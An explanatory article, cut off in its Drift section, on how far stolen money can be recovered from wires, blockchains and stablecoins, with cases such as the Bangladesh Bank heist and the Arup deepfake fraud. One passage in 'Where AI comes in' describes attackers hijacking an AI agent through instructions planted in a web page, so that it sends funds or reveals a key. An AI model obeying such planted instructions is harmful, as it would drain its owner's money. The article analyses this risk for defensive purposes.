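# Recovering Stolen Funds: Reversibility as a Limit on Damage from AI-Enabled Financial Attacks

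## What it means to undo a payment

Recovering stolen funds means returning money to its owner after a thief has moved it. This may be done by a bank, a court, the company behind a digital currency, or occasionally the thief. What they can do depends largely on the payment system that carried the money. Banks can sometimes recall a transfer, and some issuers of digital tokens can freeze them while the thief still holds them. In other systems, no one can do either.

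Whether a payment can be undone matters more now that AI systems handle money. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for someone, may hold a card number, a bank login or the key to a cryptocurrency account, and thieves have AI too. An AI-enabled theft is a costly nuisance if victims usually get their money back, but estimates of AI's dangers should count it as a permanent loss if they usually do not. It therefore matters how reliably undoing transfers can limit the damage.

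Suppose a thief steals a small firm's credentials and takes 100 dollars from its bank account and another 100 dollars in cryptocurrency.

### One hundred dollars through a bank

Money in a bank account is an entry in the bank's own books, which the bank can change and outsiders cannot. To move money between two banks, somebody has to keep a third set of books in which both have accounts. In the United States the central bank, the Federal Reserve, keeps such books, and its Fedwire service moves money from one bank's account to another's. (Banks use Fedwire mainly for large and urgent payments. A 100-dollar wire would be odd, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.)

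The thief logs in to the firm's bank as the firm and orders a $100 payment to an account at a second bank. The firm's bank deducts the money from the firm's balance and sends Fedwire a message. According to the Federal Reserve, Fedwire then authenticates the sender, checks the message's syntax, debits the sending bank's reserve account and credits the receiving bank's, confirms to the first bank and notifies the second. The second bank credits the thief. Fedwire authenticates only the sending bank. That bank is responsible for checking whether the person who logged in was authorized, and it has already accepted the thief by mistake.

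Central banks describe a completed settlement as an "irrevocable and unconditional transfer" (Reserve Bank of Australia, *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties*, 2012). *Finality* is the point after which a system's own rules no longer let anyone undo a payment. The Federal Reserve, for example, describes Fedwire transfers as "immediate, final, and irrevocable once processed".

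The law still gives the firm a limited way to cancel a wire. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states adopt, covers wires, and a federal regulation published in the eCFR applies it to Fedwire as federal law. In New York's version, the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025), the firm's chances depend on whether the receiving bank has accepted the order. Before acceptance, a cancellation works if it arrives in time for the bank to act on it. After acceptance, it works only if the bank agrees or the transfer system's rules allow it without the bank's agreement, and a bank in the middle of a chain must also cancel the order it passed on.

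Once the beneficiary's bank, here the thief's, has accepted a payment order, its agreement to cancel is no longer enough. The order must also stem from an unauthorized one, or from one of three mistakes by a sender: a duplicate, a payment to someone not entitled to it, or too large an amount. A theft with a stolen login should count as unauthorized. If the order is canceled, the law treats the acceptance as void, and the thief's bank may recover the money from the thief as far as the law of mistake and restitution allows, though little is left to recover if the thief has emptied the account. The sender owes the bank that agreed to cancel any resulting loss and expenses, including legal fees, even if the cancellation fails.

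A wire can be both "irrevocable" and "cancelled" because the two words apply to different sets of records. The Federal Reserve's entries stand, but the thief's bank, if it agrees, sends 100 dollars back in a new payment. Undoing a wire therefore means persuading identifiable institutions, each of which controls its own records, to act before the money leaves the last of them.

### The same sum on a blockchain

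Now suppose the firm keeps its 100 dollars in ether, the native currency of Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a record of transactions grouped into blocks, and many computers each keep a copy of it. No institution holds the firm's balance. The firm has a private key, a secret number it uses to sign transfers, and anyone who copies the key can sign them too.

The thief signs a transfer of the whole sum to another address. According to *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, a page of Ethereum's documentation, software on the network first checks that the account has enough ether and that the correct key made the signature. The thief's transfer passes both checks and joins a pool of waiting transactions. Every 12 seconds, the network randomly picks a *validator*, one of the computers that agree on which transactions enter the blockchain, to put waiting transactions into a block. Other validators re-run the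 transactions and vote on the result. Each validator's operator deposits at least 32 ether, which the network can destroy if the operator cheats. Neither the software nor the validators check whether the signer stole the key.

A transaction on Ethereum becomes final after two rounds of voting. This takes 16 minutes on average, according to Ben Edgington, who coordinates the work on speeding it up. Each round lasts 32 slots of 12 seconds, or 6.4 minutes, and a transaction waits on average another half a round. To reverse a final block, an attacker would have to forfeit almost 13 million ether by Edgington's count, which is at least a third of all the ether on deposit.

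The firm cannot cancel the transfer during those sixteen minutes, because it has nobody to notify and no rule to invoke. Network trouble can push a recent block off the chain, but its transactions, including the thief's, usually return to the waiting pool and enter a later block. The firm's only chance to stop the transfer comes in the seconds before a block includes it. If the firm has noticed the theft by then, it still has the key and could sign a competing transaction with a higher fee.

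The remaining option is agreement among the people who run the network. Edgington notes that they have never rewritten Ethereum's history. In 2016, however, most of them adopted a *hard fork*, a rule change that all participants must adopt to stay on the same network. It moved stolen ether out of a thief's reach and left the old blocks in place.

Payments on Bitcoin, the oldest blockchain, never become strictly final, but they become less likely to be reversed over time. Its pseudonymous inventor, Nakamoto, wanted payments that nobody could take back. In *Bitcoin*, the paper that proposed the system, Nakamoto objected that banks cannot avoid mediating disputes, that mediation raises costs, and that the possibility of reversal makes merchants wary of their customers. Bitcoin's computers compete to add blocks by using computing power, and they treat the longest chain as the true one. Reversing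 a payment therefore requires building a longer chain that omits it.

Let q be the attacker's share of the computing power and p the honest share. If q is smaller than p, the probability that an attacker who is z blocks behind ever catches up is (q/p)ᶻ. For an attacker with a tenth of the power who is five blocks behind, that is (1/9)⁵, or about 1 in 59,000. The risk to a recipient who has waited for five blocks is larger, because the attacker may have been building blocks in secret during the wait. Nakamoto accounts for this by weighting each possible number of secret blocks by its Poisson probability, with mean zq/p, and calculates a risk of about 0.09%. If the attacker has 30% of the power, the recipient must wait for 24 blocks to bring the risk below 0.1%. At 45%, the wait is 340 blocks, or more than two days at ten minutes a block.

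These odds apply to a cheat trying to take back their own payment. Nakamoto points out that even an attacker with more computing power than everyone else cannot take money that never belonged to them, because honest computers reject invalid transactions. A theft victim holds the same key as the thief and could in theory replace the stolen payment with another, but would need a large part of the network's computing power to have a good chance. To protect buyers, Nakamoto suggested escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the deal is complete, but this helps only people who arrange it before they pay.

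### Coins with and without an issuer

Network rules create bitcoin and ether, so the coins have no issuer and no company can block them. A *stablecoin* is a token that a company issues and pegs to a currency, usually the dollar. Tether and Circle, the best-known issuers, can both block an address to stop their tokens there from moving. If the firm had kept its 100 dollars in a stablecoin on Ethereum, the theft would have become final on the same schedule, but the issuer could still have blocked the thief's address an hour later. A transfer can therefore be final on the record even if the thief is unable to spend the proceeds.

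Large sums often sit with exchanges, the companies through which customers trade cryptocurrency. As White (2026) explains in *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance*, exchanges hold most customer funds in cold wallets, whose keys stay offline. They keep a smaller part in hot wallets, whose keys sit on internet-connected systems so that withdrawals can run automatically. A remote thief can reach hot wallet keys most easily.

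A thief with stablecoins has good reason to swap them for an asset without an issuer and then move it to other networks, because each move changes who could intervene. A *bridge* is a service that carries value from one blockchain to another, typically by locking tokens on the first and releasing equivalents on the second. A *layer-2 network* is a blockchain that runs on top of another, as Arbitrum runs on Ethereum.

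Bridges and exchanges commonly wait before they credit a deposit, in case its block drops off the chain. This wait also delays thieves, though it wasn't designed to, and it is getting shorter. Circle's service for moving its token between blockchains takes around 15 minutes when it waits for Ethereum's finality, Edgington reports, and about 20 seconds in a fast mode that limits the total amount in transit. Ethereum's developers hope eventually to cut finality from about 1,000 seconds to about 10. Shorter waits benefit ordinary users, but they deprive victims of minutes that matter. Thieves took a median of 17 minutes to move the funds in 60 attacks surveyed by the security firm Blockaid, according to Radar Digital's *Blockaid identifies US$ 287 million in stolen cryptocurrencies*.

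### Four things "recovered" can mean

News reports and official statements use "recovered" for at least four outcomes. *Frozen* funds are funds the thief can no longer move, though nobody has received them back. *Seized* funds are funds a state controls on a court's authority, before anyone has decided who owns them. *Returned* funds are the stolen funds themselves, back with the victims. Funds are *replenished* when someone pays the victims out of other money, which shifts the loss to whoever paid instead of undoing it.

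In a hypothetical theft, a thief takes 100 dollars from an exchange's hot wallet, 60 in a stablecoin and 40 in ether. Within the hour, the stablecoin's issuer blocks 50 dollars of it, but the thief has already swapped the other 10 for ether. The next day, the exchange credits its customers' accounts with 100 dollars of its own money. A month later, the police obtain a court order and take control of 30 of the blocked 50 dollars. A year after that, a judge awards 10 of those 30 dollars to the exchange, which receives the money.

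| Possible headline | What it counts | Who has gained |
|---|---|---|
| "50 dollars recovered" | Frozen | Nobody yet |
| "Customers recover all 100 dollars" | Replenished | The customers, at the exchange's expense |
| "Police recover 30 dollars" | Seized, all of it from the frozen 50 | Nobody yet |
| "10 dollars recovered" | Returned, all of it from the seized 30 | The exchange |

The headlines add up to 190 dollars recovered out of 100 stolen. At the end of the year, the exchange has 10 dollars back. Of the 90 it is still missing, the state holds 20, another 20 remain blocked, and the thief can still spend 50. The *recovered share*, which counts only returned funds, is 10%. Real shares can be far lower. Radar Digital reports that the share was 0.8% in Blockaid's survey.

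The broad use of "recovery" has official backing. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF, 2025), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, defines "asset recovery" as a process that runs from identifying and tracing criminal property, through freezing, seizing and confiscating it, to disposing of it, which may include returning it. By that definition, investigators who have only traced a wallet are engaged in recovery. Accounts of the October 2026 theft from the exchange Binance show the confusion. The Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) gives a single figure of over $2.9 billion for "the freezing, seizing, and/or the return" of funds, while The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) reports that Binance had got back $28 million by December 2.

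"Frozen" is also ambiguous. FATF (2019) defines a freeze as a ban on moving funds, based on the action of an authority or a court, under which the funds remain the property of whoever held an interest in them. An issuer can block an address without a court, and the block takes effect in the token's own software. A court order depends on people obeying it, so a thief may still be able to spend funds that a judge has frozen. Binance says it obtained a worldwide freezing order for $6.5 billion (DL News, *Binance obtains $6.5 billion freezing order for stolen crypto*). On the day of the theft, White put the sum that issuers had blocked at about $2.4 billion, and only this second figure measures money the thief could no longer move.

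### Where AI comes in

AI-enabled financial attacks fall into three kinds, which differ in who gives the order to pay. In the most familiar kind, the thief uses AI as a tool to write a message that tricks an employee into revealing a password, imitate a director's voice on the telephone, or find a flaw in the software that protects a wallet. In the second kind, the victim's own AI agent holds the credentials and the attacker hijacks it, for instance by planting instructions in a web page that the agent reads, so that it sends the 100 dollars or reveals the key. In the third kind, the attacker deceives the agent without taking control of it, and the agent pays a false invoice or a fake shop while doing the job its owner gave it.

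Fedwire and Ethereum record all of these payments the same way, as valid messages from accounts entitled to send them. The law on wires distinguishes them. A thief's order from a stolen login is unauthorized. A hijacked agent's order probably is too, though a bank might argue that the owner gave the agent its access. An agent that pays a false invoice acts within its authority, so its owner would have to argue that the payment was a mistake and went to someone not entitled to it. A firm has the same difficulty when a cloned voice fools an employee into paying. The distinction doesn't affect whether a blockchain transfer stands, because the rules require a valid signature, and the thief, the hijacked agent and the deceived agent can all supply one.

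An agent can also lose money without a thief. It may pay the same bill twice, add a zero or pick the wrong payee, and these three mistakes are grounds for cancelling a wire under the New York State Senate text. The owner is more likely to recover the money than after a theft, since an honest recipient may send it back. On a blockchain, however, the wrong address may belong to nobody, and then no one has a key to return the ether.

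## Recalls, chargebacks and cancelled trades in conventional finance

Recalling a bank payment is a race, in which the victim has to reach the right bank before the thief orders the next transfer.

### How a victim recalls a wire

Suppose again that a thief has wired 100 dollars out of the small firm's bank account. Once the firm notices, it calls its bank and asks for a recall. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), from its Internet Crime Complaint Center, advises victims to request any indemnification documents in the same call. An indemnity is a promise to cover the receiving bank's losses if the recall is a mistake, for instance because the receiving account belongs to an honest supplier.

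The firm's bank then sends the thief's bank a message that identifies the payment, alleges fraud and asks for the money back. If the thief's bank finds the claim plausible, it puts a hold on the account, which blocks withdrawals while it investigates. If it agrees to the recall, it sends back whatever is left. It may also refuse, or not read the message in time.

American victims can ask the FBI to press the request. Its Recovery Asset Team, founded in 2018, runs the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. According to the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, the team checks whether a case meets its criteria, then forwards the transaction details to a known contact at the recipient bank and asks for a freeze. If the victim can supply details of a "second hop" to another account, the team pursues that too. For money that has gone abroad, it works with the US Treasury's financial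 crimes unit and with FBI staff at embassies.

A known contact can help victims reach the recipient bank. In August 2025 a group of home buyers wired more than $449,000 to a thief who impersonated their attorneys by email. They told their bank, and their real attorneys separately tried to reach the recipient bank but could not. When the FBI team asked for a freeze, the recipient bank replied that the whole sum was still in the account and on hold.

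In 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases, in which thieves had tried to take $1.164 billion. Banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%, which the FBI calls the success rate. About $507 million of that was from 3,574 domestic cases and $172 million from 326 international ones. For victims aged 60 or over, banks froze only about half of the money.

These figures cover only the cases that the team took up, which are a small part of all fraud. In 2025, the FBI received more than 80,000 complaints about fraudulent call centers alone, with losses above $2.9 billion. The 58% is also the share of money frozen, not recovered, although the FBI does mention wires that the procedure reversed and funds that victims got back.

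A freeze can protect people beyond the victim who asked for it. In March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri sent more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account, and the FBI team had the account frozen. The account had also received wires from other victims, and its owner was a victim whom scammers had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the recipient bank asked the Oregon bank to confirm the instructions, which proved fraudulent, and the Oregon bank issued a recall. Federal prosecutors also filed a forfeiture action over the money, so a successful freeze may still lead to court proceedings.

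### Bangladesh Bank, 2016

The best-documented recall of a large theft worked in Sri Lanka but failed in the Philippines. In February 2016 hackers posing as Bangladesh's central bank, Bangladesh Bank, ordered the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's account. They sent the orders over SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another instructions. The New York Fed cleared five of the orders on Thursday, February 4, according to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*. One sent $20 million to Sri Lanka, and four sent $81 million to accounts under false names at a Manila branch of Rizal Commercial Banking Corp (RCBC). Another $850 million never left New York, according to Financial Advisor.

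The $20 million came back because the hackers had misspelled "foundation" in the name of the payee. Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment along, and the Sri Lankan bank both queried the payment with Bangladesh Bank because of the error. At Bangladesh Bank's request, the Sri Lankan bank canceled the payment and returned the money to the account in New York.

Bangladesh Bank's requests to stop the money sent to Manila came too late. Its SWIFT system was malfunctioning, so the bank emailed the New York Fed on Saturday and also tried fax and telephone. The Fed had closed for the weekend, as the South China Morning Post's *Faulty printer and software led to theft of US$81 million* reports. Bangladesh Bank could not send formal stop requests to six banks until Monday, which was a holiday in the Philippines.

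RCBC had already had a chance to stop the money on Friday. That afternoon, someone withdrew $22.7 million from one of the accounts and deposited it in another, opened minutes earlier at the same branch. Officials at headquarters questioned this and put a hold on the accounts at 6:27 pm. They lifted it about an hour later, after the branch manager assured them that the transactions were legitimate. *Bangladesh Officials Head to Manila to Seek Recovery of Bank Heist Money* (Toh, 2016) reconstructs what followed on Tuesday from RCBC's internal documents and the findings of a Senate inquiry.

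| Tuesday, February 9 | What happened at RCBC |
|---|---|
| 9:15 am | Bangladesh Bank's first messages reach the settlements department |
| 10:24 am | The branch begins to process withdrawals |
| 10:59 am | The settlements department sends the branch the first of four emails asking it to recall or freeze the money |
| 11:19 am | Withdrawals have reached $15.2 million |
| 11:30 am | The settlements department sends the fourth email |
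| 11:35 am | Withdrawals have reached $58.15 million |

About $43 million therefore left in the last 16 minutes, after the branch had received at least one request to stop. But RCBC told the Senate that the messages were wrongly formatted and not marked urgent, so staff got to them only in the evening. By the time the bank reported the accounts frozen, they held $68,305. Most of the money went into casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not then cover.

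In November 2016 Bangladesh received $15.25 million from the Philippines, according to Fortune (2016), less than the roughly $18 million that Toh had said in August was recovered there. Together with the $20 million from Sri Lanka, that is about 35% of the $101 million that left New York. For the Manila money alone, the recovered share is 19%. Ten years later, $66.4 million is still missing, the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026) reported when a court postponed the deadline for the police investigators' report for the hundredth time. In 2025 a Dhaka court ordered the confiscation of $81 million from RCBC, but the head of the police unit in charge could not say how long collecting it would take, according to The Financial Express.

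### Arup, 2024

Bangladesh Bank knew within two days that something was wrong, but the engineering firm Arup did not, because the thieves had persuaded its own employee to send the money. In mid-January 2024, a member of the finance staff in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee had doubts, but put them aside after a video call with what looked like the financial officer and several colleagues, all of whom were deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people). Fortune (2024) reports that the employee then sent $25.6 million in 15 transfers.

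The transfers went to five bank accounts over a week, according to the South China Morning Post. Police learned of the fraud on January 29, after all 15 had been sent, Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported. Nobody has publicly reported any recovery.

There was no stolen login for a bank to spot, because the orders came from an employee whose job was to send such payments. The FBI stresses fast reporting above everything else, but victims can't report a theft until they know about it, and a convincing deepfake delays that. Because the payments were spread over a week, Arup had a chance to limit its losses that victims of a single large transfer don't have. A phone call to the real financial officer after the first payment would have prevented the other 14, and perhaps let Arup recover the first.

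AI-assisted fraud is no longer rare. In 2025, the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses above $893 million, according to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird.

### When someone else pays the victim

If a recall fails, the payment system's rules may still require someone to compensate the victim. The oldest such arrangement is the *chargeback* on card payments. A cardholder disputes a charge with the bank that issued the card, which sends the charge back through the card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the shop's bank. The shop's bank then takes the money from the shop. The shop can contest this with evidence such as proof of delivery, and the network settles disputes that the banks can't. Cardholders often have around four months to start a chargeback.

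A chargeback takes money back from a thief only if the thief ran the shop and the shop's bank still holds some of the money. If the thief used a stolen card at an honest online shop, the cardholder also gets a refund, but the thief keeps the goods and the shop bears the loss. If the shop had put the buyer through an extra identity check, the card network's rules usually shift that loss to the bank that issued the card.

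American consumers' bank accounts have a different protection, the federal Regulation E, which covers debit cards and most electronic transfers. A consumer who reports a lost card or stolen access code within two business days of discovering the loss bears at most $50 of the unauthorized transfers. After that the limit is $500, and a consumer who leaves a fraudulent transfer on a bank statement unreported for more than 60 days may bear all losses that occur after the 60 days. The bank generally has ten business days to investigate, and if it needs longer, it must usually credit the account provisionally in the meantime. The bank pays whether or not it can recover anything from the thief, so it normally bears the loss.

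Regulation E doesn't cover business accounts or wires sent over Fedwire, so it doesn't protect the small firm in the example. It also covers only unauthorized transfers, which generally excludes payments that a thief tricks people into sending themselves. As with wires, it is unclear whether a transfer made by a hijacked AI agent counts as authorized. If a consumer gives someone the means to use an account, that person's transfers count as authorized until the consumer tells the bank otherwise, and a bank could argue that the same rule applies to an agent. The consumer could reply that the attacker, not the agent, initiated the transfer.

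Britain requires payment firms to refund people who were tricked into paying. Regulators call these scams *authorised push payment* (APP) fraud because the victim authorizes the payment. Since October 7, 2024, firms have had to refund eligible victims up to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving firms each pay half. The requirement covers domestic payments that consumers, very small businesses and small charities make through Faster Payments, the country's instant payment system, or through its system for large same-day payments. Firms may deduct up to £100 and may reject claims from customers who took too little care.

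In the first 18 months, victims got back 88% of the money lost in cases the rules cover, or £316 million, according to the country's Payment Systems Regulator, the PSR (2026). Firms rejected only 3% of claims for carelessness and closed 82% of all claims within five business days. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that the refunded share of all APP losses rose from 54% before the requirement to 65% after it. Much of the rest was lost in payments the rules don't cover, such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges and transfers between two accounts in the same person's name. A thief who persuades victims to buy cryptocurrency first can therefore leave them with no refund and little hope of a recall.

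All of these refunds replace the victim's money without recovering it from the criminals. Silvija Krupena of the payments firm RedCompass Labs told Payment Expert (2026) that Britain had built "an expensive refund mechanism, not a prevention system", and that criminals were still walking away with the money. She is right about the refunds but probably wrong about prevention. Frontier Economics found that the value of APP fraud over Faster Payments fell by about 21% from its 2023 level, or £73 million a year, with the steepest fall at the firms that had had the most fraud. The reviewers could not isolate the effect of the refund requirement because it reached every firm at once, which left no comparison group. Some fraud may also have moved to payments that the requirement doesn't cover. Still, the pattern fits the idea that firms try harder to stop thefts once they have to pay for them. The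 requirement cost firms an estimated £44 to £56 million a year in extra controls and administration, but their total refund bill stayed about the same because the fall in fraud offset the more generous refunds.

Neither Regulation E nor the British requirement would help a company of Arup's size. Large firms have to rely on recalls, insurance and their own checks.

### Instant payments

A recall is more likely to succeed the longer the thief has to wait before moving the money on. Older payment systems delayed thieves as a side effect of processing payments in batches or closing at night, because the money could not be moved on until the first payment had gone through. Britain's Faster Payments and FedNow, the instant service that the Federal Reserve opened in 2023, move money in near real time at any hour of any day. The thief can forward it at once to what Frontier Economics calls a "second-generation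 mule", an account that receives stolen funds from another such account rather than directly from the victim. Each transfer adds a bank that the recall must reach. With FedNow, the sender's bank can request the money back, but the receiving bank doesn't have to agree.

Thieves can also spread the money at the first step. The FBI reports that after taking over a bank account, they may send 50 or more transfers at once to accounts at several banks. These transfers go through the ordinary US batch system, so speed isn't the only problem. The victim may also need a separate freeze for each account.

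If a bank cannot rely on getting stolen money back, it has to catch the theft before it pays. Since October 30, 2024, British law has let payment firms hold an outgoing payment for longer when they suspect fraud, as Frontier Economics notes in its technical report. This restores some of the lost time, but only for payments that look suspicious. Designers of new systems can build in such delays from the start.

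### Cancelled trades

Stock exchanges can cancel trades without the other party's consent. They do this more often for errors and market breakdowns than for thefts, and they decide whether to cancel based on the trade's price.

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes in what is now called the flash crash. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000, because the only offers left were placeholder quotes that dealers never expected anyone to accept. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the exchanges agreed after the market closed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 pm at a price at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports more than 20,000 canceled orders in over 300 securities.

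If a share had last traded at $40 before the crash, the exchanges would have cancelled a sale at $15, 62.5% below that price. A sale at $17 would have stood, and the seller would have lost $23 a share. More than 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes changed hands within 10% of their earlier price, but people who sold at 30% or 50% below it got nothing back. The exchanges chose the 60% cutoff for cancellations that same evening, and the SEC later criticized the process as "not sufficiently clear or transparent".

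Cancelling was practical because US share trades then took three days to settle, so the exchanges could act before the shares and money had moved. The cancellations still hurt some innocent traders. Someone who had bought at a depressed price and resold at a normal one could lose the purchase but remain bound by the sale.

The SEC then approved rules that set the thresholds in advance, and they were soon tested. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent four million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013). Knight lost about $460 million. The Trade reported that the New York Stock Exchange reviewed trading in 148 stocks and cancelled trades in only six.

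Most of the erroneous trades stood. When an event hit 20 or more stocks at once, the exchange's rule allowed a trade to be cancelled only if its price was at least 30% away from a reference price. Knight had made far too many trades, but mostly at prices much closer to normal. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, refused to make an exception, saying there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" from Knight's mistakes, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. Other financial firms rescued Knight, whose shareholders lost 70% of their stake.

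The refusal protected the traders on the other side, who had dealt in good faith and needed to know that their trades would hold. It also means that if an AI trading agent made thousands of bad trades at ordinary prices, its owner would be left with the losses, as Knight was. The same would happen if a hijacked agent sold shares near the market price, because no one could tell from the price that the trades were errors.

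## Freezes by token issuers

A stablecoin issuer can freeze tokens even after a payment is final, without any other institution's consent. By contrast, stock exchanges could cancel trades from the flash crash because the shares and money had not yet changed hands.

### How a freeze works

A stablecoin is a *smart contract*, a program that runs on a blockchain. It keeps a table of how many tokens each address owns, and a transfer is a request to change two entries in that table. Whoever writes the program can make it refuse requests from certain addresses. Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC both have a *blocklist* for this purpose.

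Suppose the thief who robbed the small firm holds 50 stolen USDT at some address. To freeze them, Tether calls a function named addBlackList, which marks the address as blocked. *Tether destroyBlackFunds* (2026), a guide by the blockchain security company BlockSec, reproduces the code. Once the address is marked, the contract rejects every transfer out of it, although the balance still reads 50. Another function, removeBlackList, clears the mark and lets the holder spend again. Tether can call both functions without the thief's key.

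Only Tether can call these functions. A court can order Tether to block an address but cannot block one itself. According to BlockSec, several of Tether's key holders must sign, and there is a delay between proposing a call and executing it. *The Tether Freeze Regime* (2026), a study by the data company Bitquery of every USDT freeze up to August 12, 2026, instead describes a single key. In both accounts, nobody outside Tether has to approve.

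Circle assigns the job of blocking USDC addresses to an account that its contract documentation calls the "blacklister". A blocked USDC address can neither send nor receive, but a blocked USDT address can still receive. Bitquery found that people had sent $918 million to USDT addresses that were already blocked. The senders' wallets showed ordinary successful payments, and only Tether can release the money.

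Issuers block addresses, not individual tokens. If a thief deposits stolen USDC with an exchange that pools its customers' money at one address, Circle can freeze the stolen part only by freezing everyone's USDC at that address. Under its access denial policy, Circle may object to a court order that would require this.

A freeze is also an ordinary transaction, so it has to get into a block before the thief's next transfer. *Ordering Power is Sanctioning Power* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studied freezes on Ethereum from 2017 to August 2025 and found that at least 7.3% of the blocked USDT addresses and 18.7% of the blocked USDC addresses were already empty when the freeze took effect.

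### Burning and reissuing

To return the 50 USDT to the firm, Tether must first burn, or destroy, the frozen tokens. It does this by calling a function named destroyBlackFunds, which checks that the address is on the blocklist, sets its balance to zero and lowers the total supply by 50. Tether then issues 50 new tokens to its own account and sends them to the firm or the police in an ordinary transfer. The total supply ends up unchanged, and the dollars backing the tokens don't move.

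Tether cannot undo a burn. If it burns tokens without issuing replacements, it keeps dollars that nobody can claim, so a burn does not necessarily mean the money was returned.

Tether asks for more evidence before a burn than before a freeze. BlockSec reports that Tether can freeze an address within minutes or hours of a law enforcement request. For a burn, it wants a court order, a sanctions decision, or a victim's petition with evidence that traces the money, and it rechecks the tracing itself, since destroying an innocent person's tokens could get it sued. The burn usually comes six to eighteen months after the freeze. The largest balance Tether destroyed on June 18, 2025, the day of its biggest burn, was $87.5 million at an address it had frozen in November 2023.

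Circle's contract has no equivalent of destroyBlackFunds. Accounts that Circle authorizes to create USDC can burn only the tokens they hold themselves. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) has described a criminal complaint in Wisconsin that resulted from this limit. In 2025 a man in Walworth County converted savings into USDC and sent them to a fake investment platform on the advice of a stranger who had texted him. That August a court ordered Circle to freeze about 381,000 USDC, and Circle did so immediately. In December a judge signed a warrant requiring Circle to invalidate the frozen tokens and send the same number of new ones to the sheriff. Circle replied that it could not do this, and prosecutors charged it with a misdemeanor for disobeying the court. Circle calls the complaint meritless, disputes the court's jurisdiction and says that prosecutors ignored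 its offers to compensate the victim another way.

Circle is right about its current code, but its documentation explains how it can replace that code. Joshua Cooper-Duckett, who traces cryptocurrency for Cryptoforensic Investigators, made the same point to ICIJ. But Circle may not need to change its code. In a footnote to its court filing, it said it had reached a general agreement with federal prosecutors under which it could freeze some tokens permanently and compensate victims, apparently by issuing new tokens of equal value. Since nobody could ever redeem the old tokens, the dollars behind them could back the new ones. The same method could matter far more in the Binance case, in which the United States is seeking forfeiture of more than $1.1 billion in USDC (Thompson, 2026, *DOJ Seeks Forfeiture of $1.1B in USDC Tied to Binance Hack*).

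New York prosecutors suspect a financial motive for Circle's reluctance. In a letter to US senators, they pointed out that Circle earns interest on the assets behind frozen tokens as long as it does not pay them out. Tether has the same incentive, but in Circle's case it was small. ICIJ cites an estimate of at least 119 million frozen USDC, which at 4% interest would earn about $5 million a year for a company worth $17 billion. The incentive would be stronger if a billion dollars were frozen for years.

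### Before or after a court order

Tether blocks some addresses at the request of law enforcement, without waiting for a court. Circle says it blocks addresses only when the law compels it. Its policy generally prohibits blocking except to respond to threats to Circle's own token network, such as the theft of the keys that create USDC, or to comply with laws and legal orders from authorities with jurisdiction over Circle. A theft from another platform falls under neither exception until an authority intervenes. Circle lifts a block once the authority confirms that the order no longer applies or that a security incident is over.

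The argument for Tether's approach is speed, since a stablecoin transfer takes seconds and a court order takes far longer. Scott Simons, a Milwaukee County detective, told ICIJ that he had seen more than a dozen cases in which Circle either declined a request to freeze or received the court order too late. Freezing early also does less harm than it might seem, because an issuer can lift a mistaken freeze but cannot retrieve money that has gone.

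Circle replies that a private company should not decide who loses access to their money. Its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said that letting a company do so would create a "very significant moral quandary", according to The Defiant. Circle's *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026) argues that the legal process protects every holder from arbitrary or politically motivated freezes. The company admits that the tools for faster intervention already exist, and asks lawmakers for a *safe harbor*, a rule that would shield issuers that act quickly against suspected crime. Without one, an issuer that freezes the wrong person's money on a tip risks a lawsuit.

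Governments can later reverse their legal orders, however. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a *mixer*, which pools many users' deposits so that observers cannot match them to withdrawals. Circle froze the USDC in the sanctioned wallets (The Block, *Circle freezes USDC funds in Tornado Cash's US Treasury-sanctioned wallets*). Tether did not follow, and said that freezing some accounts could be "reckless" (Schwartz, 2022, *Tether ignores Treasury's sanction of Tornado Cash*). In March 2025 the government took Tornado Cash addresses off the sanctions list. By using its own discretion instead of deferring to the law as Circle did, Tether had spared holders a freeze that the authorities later abandoned.

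Both companies now face stronger legal pressure to be able to freeze tokens. The GENIUS Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires stablecoin issuers to have the technical means to seize, freeze or burn tokens and to comply with lawful orders to do so. *Seizure of Frozen Crypto Wallets on Circle*, a defense lawyer's guide, quotes the act as requiring that such an order come from a court or an authorized federal agency. The act leaves Circle and Tether free to respond differently in the hours before an order arrives.

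### The Drift theft

Those hours decided the outcome at Drift, a derivatives exchange on the Solana blockchain. On April 1, 2026, thieves took $285 million from it in under 12 minutes. According to BlockSec, investigators linked the thieves to North Korea and found that they had spent months infiltrating Drift's team. Blockworks Research's *Drift gets drained* dates the technical preparation to March 23. By March 30, the thieves could use two of the five keys that controlled the exchange, enough to approve their own instructions.

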